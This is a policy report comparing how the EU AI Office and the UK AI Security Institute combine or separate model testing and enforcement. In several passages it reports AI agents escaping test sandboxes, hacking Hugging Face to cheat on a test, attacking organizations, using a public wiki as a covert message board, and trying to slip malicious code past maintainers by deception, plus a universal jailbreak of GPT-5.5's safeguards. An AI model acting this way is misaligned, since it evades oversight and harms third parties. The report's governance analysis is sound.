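# Combining or Separating AI Testing and Regulatory Enforcement in One Public Body

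## What testing, advising and enforcement involve, and how one body can hold them

Since 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up public bodies to test the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these bodies are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes, and this report calls both "testing institutes". Most can only test models, and only with the consent of the developer, the company that built the model. They cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Union instead gave one organization, its AI Office, both the job of testing models and the power to fine developers. Governments now writing AI laws have to choose one of these designs or something in between. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and polluting factories faced much the same choice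 long before AI.

### A finding before release

In the spring of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its launch, and OpenAI described the results in the model's system card, the safety report published with a new model. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute's staff drew conclusions mainly about small, poorly protected companies. They also attacked the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from misusing such skill. After six hours of expert work, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied.

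OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute could not determine whether the changes fixed the vulnerability, because the version it received had a configuration fault. The final version blocked the serious attacks that other outside testers had found. OpenAI's internal safety group judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model.

The fixes may well have worked, but the institute could not insist on a working copy, delay the launch by a week or penalize anyone if the fixes failed. OpenAI decided whether to launch. If an agency with legal powers had run the same tests, one of its officials would also have had a decision to make, and OpenAI's staff would have known that when they chose what to show the testers.

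The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed fortyfold. A rule against releasing a model until testers find no vulnerabilities would therefore stop every release, so somebody has to judge how much vulnerability is acceptable.

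### Five functions

*Evaluation*, or testing, is a structured examination of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It requires machine-learning researchers and people who know how real hackers or weapons makers work. It also requires more access than a customer gets. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied one copy close to the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Testers need no statute if the developer is willing. The British and American institutes use voluntary access agreements, under which developers let them examine models without being legally required to.

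*Advice* means telling the developer, or ministers, what a finding implies and what might fix the problem. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and gave the company their findings before the public release, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. An adviser relies much more on trust and frequent contact than on law, and the developer is free to ignore the advice.

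*Rule-making* sets requirements for all developers in advance. The rules specify which models they cover, what tests the makers of those models must run, and what level of risk is unacceptable. This takes authority from a legislature, lawyers to draft the rules, and technical staff. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a political philosopher who had worked at the American institute, gave the example of a law requiring digital watermarks, which legislators could pass easily but nobody could enforce until experts had worked out a technical standard.

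*Investigation* concerns the developer's conduct, while evaluation concerns the model, as with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. Whether a company has broken a rule depends on what the rule required, what its staff knew and what they did about it. To find out, investigators want emails, test logs and interviews. They need the legal power to compel these because a company under suspicion has little reason to volunteer them.

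*Sanction* is the binding consequence, such as an order to change the model, a restriction on its sale or a fine. Imposing one takes mostly legal skills, and the decision-maker must give reasons that can survive an appeal. *Enforcement* usually means the powers of investigation and sanction together.

A combined body both evaluates AI models and enforces rules on their developers. In a separated arrangement, one organization evaluates and another enforces. Either the evaluator or the enforcer may also give advice or make rules, which is one reason real agencies are hard to classify.

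### Why the first institutes had no powers

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. That November, he announced at a summit in Bletchley Park that a government taskforce on advanced models would become a permanent institute.

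The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave three reasons for creating the institute. Developers tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. And ministers could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand. In the same paper, the government said the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It would pass its findings to regulators, policymakers and companies, and exchange information voluntarily. The government planned to learn from this work first and use the findings to inform regulation later.

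According to Reich, the Biden administration persuaded the leading developers in 2023 to let the government test their newest models before release, and Vice President Kamala Harris then announced at Bletchley an American institute to run the tests. Congress never authorized or funded the institute, so it had no statute that could give it enforcement powers. Reich thinks the companies agreed readily because they could then say that they were not grading their own homework, and because the testing might reduce their liability if something went wrong. The institute's staff worried about the effect on liability and kept repeating that they did not certify models as safe.

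Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, treat the absence of regulatory powers as a defining trait of all three institutes. They argue that such powers would have brought bureaucratic procedure and political fights, and that without them small expert teams could move fast and recruit well. This is their interpretation of the benefits, not a record of what ministers intended. They also suggest that companies cooperated partly because they expected tougher measures if they refused. If so, the voluntary system has always depended in part on the possibility that someone other than the institutes would impose those measures.

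Both older institutes have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now listed on NIST's page as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The range of arrangements

Between full combination and full separation there are several stopping points.

| Arrangement | How it works | Nearest example |
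|---|---|---|
| Fully combined body | One organization tests models, investigates developers and imposes penalties | The EU's AI Office |
| Combined body with internal separation | One organization does both, but its rules keep testing or advisory staff apart from those who investigate or decide cases | France's nuclear safety authority since its 2025 merger |
| Separate bodies with referral | A testing institute passes findings to an agency that can act on them | The British institute, beside sectoral regulators (authorities with powers over one field, such as medicines or finance) |
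| Separate bodies with a use restriction | One body gathers safety information, and a rule stops the enforcer from using it to punish whoever gave it | Confidential incident reports in American aviation |
| Licensed private auditors | Government licenses private firms to check developers' safety measures | The "independent verification organizations" in recent US bills |

A referral and a use restriction both link two separate bodies, but they have opposite effects on a developer. If Britain had an AI regulator, the institute would send it the GPT-5.5 jailbreak under a referral system, and the regulator could open a case against OpenAI. With a use restriction, the regulator might learn of the jailbreak and even demand a repair, but it could not fine OpenAI based on what the company had shown the testers. A legislature can also combine the two, for example by allowing referral only where a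 developer has lied.

Separating testing from enforcement also does not guarantee that a regulator will make the decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the head of the US center held the government's technical meetings with Anthropic, while the pressure to reopen access to the company's models came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Testing was separate from decision-making, but political officials made the decisions.

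### The arguments for separation

The best-known argument for separation concerns *developer candor*, a developer's willingness to share unflattering information that it can't be forced to disclose. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British testers that year: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring systems. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and many fixes followed. Supporters of separation expect a company's lawyers to stop much of this sharing if the testers can also fine the company. Economists have modeled this trade-off between candor and enforcement for polluting firms.

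Advising also conflicts with enforcement. An official who helped design a safeguard is badly placed to judge it later, and may go easy on it or, foreseeing the problem, refuse to give advice at all. The developer also cannot tell whether an official's friendly question is the start of an enforcement case.

Enforcement could also compromise testers' scientific independence. Testers should report what they found and how unsure they are, but if a penalty depends on the wording, lawyers and ministers have a reason to interfere with it. Reich argues that democracies need public scientific bodies with some insulation from partisan politics, and offers the Federal Reserve as an imperfect example. A body does not gain that insulation just by lacking enforcement powers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the American center, which cannot fine anyone, were informally reporting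 to a White House office.

### The arguments for combination

Supporters of combining testing and enforcement argue that an institute without enforcement powers can find a serious fault but cannot require the developer to repair it, as with GPT-5.5. A combined body can order the repair and check it without first persuading a second agency that the finding is sound.

Developers can withdraw access to their models if they give it voluntarily. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld one, Mythos 5.1. Variengien and Martinet's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) contrasts voluntary access with that of the EU's AI Office, which is guaranteed by law.

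The work also requires skills that very few people have. The British institute has about 100 staff. It pays those below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, The New York Times reports, and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions. Two agencies would compete for the same recruits, and the one that lost might have to rely on reports its own staff could not assess when enforcing rules.

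Some of these arguments are more about particular powers than about whether one body should both test and enforce. A legislature could give a testing institute a legal right of access but no power to fine, which would address the complaint that developers can refuse access while mostly avoiding the conflict between advising and policing. It could also create a combined body and restrict its use of test information for enforcement. That might keep developers candid, but only if they trusted the restriction.

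### Promoting an industry and regulating it

The conflict between advising and policing is different from the older conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, though people often confuse the two. An agency whose job includes making an industry grow has a reason to overlook that industry's dangers. This was the main complaint against the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974.

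The promotion conflict comes from an agency's goals. The advising–policing conflict arises even in an agency whose only goal is safety, because it comes from how the agency gets its information and whom it has helped. The two conflicts therefore need different remedies. Moving promotional work to another ministry does not reassure a developer who fears that a frank admission will be used as evidence, and keeping advisers separate from investigators does not address a minister's desire for the industry to boom.

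A testing institute with no enforcement powers can still face a conflict between testing AI and promoting it. Britain partly separated these roles at the start. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's safety research and evaluations would move to the new institute, while the science ministry would keep the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability. But the institute sat inside that ministry, and its founding paper said that safer AI would lead to wider adoption. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. In the United States, one center has both aims. NIST describes its center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and for research on both "harnessing and securing" commercial systems.

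## The EU AI Office: testing, guidance and fines in one body

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The office is legally part of the Commission. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of the office as a mention of the Commission, according to the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of part of the law. The office works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and the Commission decides on any fine the office proposes.

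The EU AI Office combines testing, advice, rule-making, investigation and sanction. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a collaborative first year in which officials worked with companies and others on a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act defines these as models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and it classes the most capable as carrying "systemic risk". The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way for developers to meet their legal duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information.

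The office also promotes European AI. In November 2026, officials reported on both their enforcement and their innovation work in one session of the Act's Advisory Forum, a consultative group with business and non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office enforces two sets of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

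### From a question to a recall

Three articles of the Act set out the office's powers in sequence. Under Article 91, it can require companies to provide information, such as technical documentation, training-data summaries and reports on a model. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company faces a fine if it ignores both.

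Article 92 lets the office test models after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The office may evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to show whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a risk at EU level, even if nobody suspects a breach. The Act's drafters expected such investigations to follow, in particular, a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which must give reasons and relevant facts.

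To evaluate a model, the office can request access through an API, the interface that outside programmers use to run the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal. Outside experts, including panel members, can do the testing for the office. A further regulation governs how those experts are chosen and the technical means of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates this regulation to 10 August 2026.

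This is a stronger right than the British institute has, though it may cover less. Article 92 does not mention special versions of a model, such as the less restricted GPT-5.5 that British testers received, and a developer could dispute whether "further appropriate technical means" includes them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, so the office may struggle to compel a test before launch.

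The EU's experience with Anthropic's models suggests that access still depends heavily on the developer's consent. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) was published on 10 September, more than a month after the power to compel access took effect. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the AI Office's powers began. Supporters of separate testing bodies could cite this offer, since ENISA cannot fine anyone under the AI Act, but it is one case, and ENISA's specialty in cybersecurity may also explain it.

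Under Article 93, the office can request that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can settle an investigation by changing its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Advice and enforcement are closest at this stage, because the officials who help shape a commitment belong to the body that would punish the developer for breaking it.

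### One ceiling for fines

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to carry out a requested measure, or denies access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, and 3% or €15 million for other breaches, but the Act contains no such lower cap for these developers. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which uses them for companies that mislead national authorities.

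The difference matters a good deal for testing. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion suspects that an evaluation will expose a serious breach. With a 1% cap on refusing access, it could lock the testers out and risk at most €200 million instead of €600 million. Under the actual rule it risks up to €600 million for the refusal alone, and the office can still pursue the breach by other means. (The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

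When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and take account of any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or the code of practice. It must hear the developer before imposing the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

### Speaking frankly to a future enforcer

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office could not enforce these duties for the first year. During that year it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". The office planned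 to continue them after August 2026, if anything more often, and to use its formal powers where they fell short.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls that year's supervision very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers, so this is the developers' perspective. But Mätzler is describing how officials behaved before they could fine anyone, and does not say how much the developers told them.

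An engineer might mention in one of these conversations that a model got out of its test environment the month before. The officials might suggest a better design. They might also send an Article 91 request for the logs, which the company must answer completely, and use the logs to build a case. A promise never to quote the conversation would do little to protect the company, because the officials would already know which logs to ask for.

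Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and source code from disclosure, and the August regulation covers confidential information in proceedings that may end in a fine. Members of the Scientific Panel also sign declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. These rules keep a developer's secrets from competitors and the public, but Articles 92 and 101 do not restrict how the Commission itself uses the information. If anything, Article 92 suggests that the Commission may use it for enforcement. It allows a structured dialogue before a test to gather information about a developer's internal testing and safeguards, and one permitted purpose of the test is to assess whether the developer is complying.

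Developers still have reasons to talk to the office. If they say too little, the office may send a formal request, and an incomplete answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Commitments can end a case before any finding of wrongdoing. In August 2026, the companies already in close dialogue with the office seem to have received fewer formal requests than the others. The public record is too thin to show whether this mix of rewards and threats produces more or less candor than the British arrangement.

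### The first formal requests

The first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, three weeks after the powers took effect. By 26 August, Virkkunen had confirmed them to Euractiv without naming the recipients. She said that some developers of the most advanced models had received one, but not all, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with certain developers for months. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later said that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

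One of the two sets of questions was about safety. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor a model's use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. So the office was using its legal powers partly to find out whether other people's voluntary tests were working.

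The second set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Here the order matches the office's stated policy of asking informally first and then sending formal questions to companies that do not reply. The Commission has not published the answers to either set.

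Mätzler reports that around the same time the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel matters for candor because it lets the office get unflattering information without relying on what a company's lawyers choose to share.

### The escaped agents

In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of its kind. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

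More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date could matter because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. A combined body can use an incident report both as safety information and as possible evidence that the developer reported too late.

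On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Until then the Commission had said it was in close contact with both companies. On 9 October, the day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks.

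OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of one body moving from cooperation to compulsion. If the British institute had received inadequate documents, it could only have asked again. But OpenAI and Anthropic also learned that voluntary disclosure did not spare them a formal inquiry, and other developers presumably noticed.

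In November the Commission sent further questions, Uuk reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By the spokesperson's account, the office had not yet used its power to demand access to models for testing in either case, though both cases concern how models behave.

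Any proceedings would start with an argument over whether the law applies. The incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argued in October that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption covers models before they go on the market, so it would help a developer less if the escaped model was already on sale. According to the office's FAQ, developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin well before release. Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

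### Who does the testing

According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the powers took effect. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The British institute has more than twice as many, and none of them have to send formal requests, run cases or defend decisions in court. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

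Outside help can only partly make up for the AI Office's staff shortage. The Commission can appoint experts for a particular evaluation, ENISA supports the department that houses the AI Office, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Contractors can build and run tests, but someone inside the office still has to understand the results well enough to defend them against a developer's own scientists.

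With so few people, the Office would struggle to keep testers apart from the officials who handle cases. Articles 92 and 101 do not require this separation. They assign testing and fining to the same institution and let its managers divide the work. Outside experts are somewhat more independent, since panel members serve in a personal capacity and most work in universities. But Article 92 alone does not stop a member who voted for an alert about a model from then testing that model for the Commission.

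### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission already supervises the largest online platforms directly under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Christoph treats this as the closest guide to how the AI Office might behave. Those platforms' duties began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph argues that the early cases made platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office has moved at a similar speed, making requests after three weeks and, if Bloomberg is right, opening proceedings after four or five months.

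The team that enforced the Digital Services Act had some advantages over the AI Office. It was larger, had experience from years of competition cases, and could seek higher fines, up to 6% of turnover. Even so, the first fine, €120 million against X, came only in December 2025, two years after the case opened. Several generations of AI models would be released during a case of that length. For a dangerous model already in use, a binding commitment or a restriction under Article 93 would therefore be more useful than a fine, and either would need good test results early on.

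The Commission is the only enforcer of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, so developers cannot seek out a more lenient one. By contrast, 27 national authorities share enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and critics have accused some of them of being understaffed and inconsistent.

Most public criticism of the office so far is that it may do too little. Christoph warns that if the dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a fight. In November several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter asking EU leaders to back the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check details such as evaluation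 results and computing power. On this view, the main advantage of a combined body is that it can test a claim before acting on it, but the office mostly can't do this until the EU hires more testers.

Other critics doubt that the law will change much, even if it is enforced well. Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager at the security company Span, told Help Net Security that awareness of how AI tools handle data may matter more than the rules. Virkkunen responds to such doubts by saying that the Act gives companies legal certainty while protecting the public. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini.

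The office's place inside the Commission also creates a political difficulty. The Commission wants a stronger European AI industry, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the targets of its first major inquiry, are both American. The signatories of the open letter argue that strict enforcement would benefit European companies. Even if they are right, this gives an American developer grounds to suspect that a fine has more to do with industrial policy than with safety. Diplomacy could instead encourage leniency, because the Commission is also trying to persuade the US government to support a global agreement on AI.

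## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without powers, beside sectoral regulators

Britain separates AI testing from enforcement, which the EU has combined. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and gives advice, while older regulators enforce the law, each in its own field. AISI calls itself a "mission-driven research organisation" at the heart of government. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its priorities without a vote in Parliament.

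Ministers have already renamed and moved the institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at a conference in Munich in February 2025. Kyle (2025) then told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science ministry that housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work.

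### Close to ministers

According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the same department now leads on getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office will pursue AI's benefits for growth and public services. The institute therefore still works alongside officials whose job is to spread the technology it tests.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that included work on economic growth. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone has softened a test result, but if a developer or an opposition politician suspected it, the institute could not point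 to a law that protects its findings from ministers.

Closeness to government also gives the institute influence that few regulators could match. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and called the session the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

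The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives this total but no separate figure for the institute.

### Regulation at the point of use

Successive governments have left binding rules to existing regulators. Ofcom covers communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner covers data protection, and other authorities cover medicines, finance and competition. A March 2023 government white paper gave these regulators five general principles to apply to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The principles are not law, and in a June 2026 House of Lords debate one member asked the government to put them on a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The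 member quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants statutory powers over AI, as calling the present approach "chronically insufficient".

When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions, the UK government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, and that data protection, competition and equality law already applied. Ministers call this approach regulation "at the point of use". The institute supplies technical knowledge. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in January 2026 a minister described the institute's research as advice that the government takes very seriously.

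Relying on sectoral regulators is sensible for many uses of AI. A medicines regulator knows much more than an AI tester about whether a diagnostic tool is good enough for a hospital, and the same model may be harmless in one field and dangerous in another. The regulators also have enforcement powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

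The sectoral approach works less well for dangers that aren't specific to one sector, such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. The financial regulator could have asked a bank about the model if the bank had built it into its services, and the Information Commissioner could have investigated a company's security if it had lost personal data in an attack. But neither could have decided whether OpenAI should release a model with that weakness, because nobody in Britain has that job.

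### From a finding to a regulator

A finding like this would go to the developer first. The institute might then brief government departments and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on cyber defense but does not regulate AI developers. From there the finding could go to a regulator, though no statute sets out when the institute must share a finding or how a regulator must respond.

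A regulator that did receive the finding would have to connect it to a rule in its own field and probably gather its own evidence. The institute often tests special versions of a model, with some filters turned off, under an agreement with the developer. The regulator would have to show what the version on the British market does, and might have to use its own legal powers to get the records.

There seems to be no public case in which a finding by the institute led a British regulator to act against a developer. The best-known alleged failure concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Dodds, in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Commons that the institute's testing before release "did not prevent" Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. This is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't establish that the institute tested Grok's image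 tools or knew about the weakness. Even if the institute did know, it could only have warned xAI or the government.

A referral to Ofcom might not have been enough. In a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025), an MP called deepfake pornography a "glaring omission" from the Online Safety Act and said Parliament was only then fixing it with another bill. If the MP was right, Ofcom would have had no clear rule to enforce.

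The institute's findings have a better chance of reaching regulated companies through security standards. After several AI agents acted beyond their instructions in the summer of 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the government would consider stronger protections in the framework that regulators use to assess cyber defenses, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and NCSC guidance. He promised that the institute would contribute evidence and expertise. A discovery about a model could therefore eventually change what a power company or hospital must do to protect itself, though the model's developer would have no new duty.

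### What voluntary access has delivered

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to let the institute test new models before release. In May 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some models in time, according to Computer Weekly. The committee urged the next government to name any developer that refused access, according to an announcement on WiredGov. Testing had begun by then, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* describes questions at the time about whether the institute had asked for any safety changes.

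At least some companies later gave the institute much better access, which led to OpenAI's many fixes in 2025. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Developers also let the institute turn off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, which it calls a privilege of being a "trusted testing partner".

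The same Lords exchange showed a newer weakness, which is that the US government may be able to interrupt the institute's access to American models. A member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off Mythos and Fable for everyone who was not a US citizen, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute was running a Mythos model by late July, so any interruption to its work was fairly short. But the White House asked in September that US testers go first, so the institute now needs the developer's consent and, for American models, may need Washington's as well.

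A British law could only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company under conflicting orders from its own government would have to disobey one government or the other. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, acknowledges that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Chinese developers also release many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The institute can test those without permission, but only after release, when nobody can withdraw them.

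The committee praised the institute's work and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. It also pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Even if every developer handed over every model on time, there would probably still be no guarantee of action after a disagreement.

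### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

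The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, told GitHub (the site that hosted the software project) and contacted others affected. A week later the institute published an account in which it openly acknowledged its mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and some of the tasks contained errors that made them harder. The account does not list any regulator among those the institute informed.

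Narayan's statement to Parliament was harsher in one respect. Narayan said that existing best practice, including the NCSC's advice, together with thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", including the institute's own. The institute had therefore failed to take the kind of precautions that another part of government already advised on, and nobody outside the institute had checked whether it was taking them.

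The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, the institute's own security limited Britain's most sensitive testing. A licensing authority might have ordered a similar pause, but the institute imposed this one itself and decided when to lift it.

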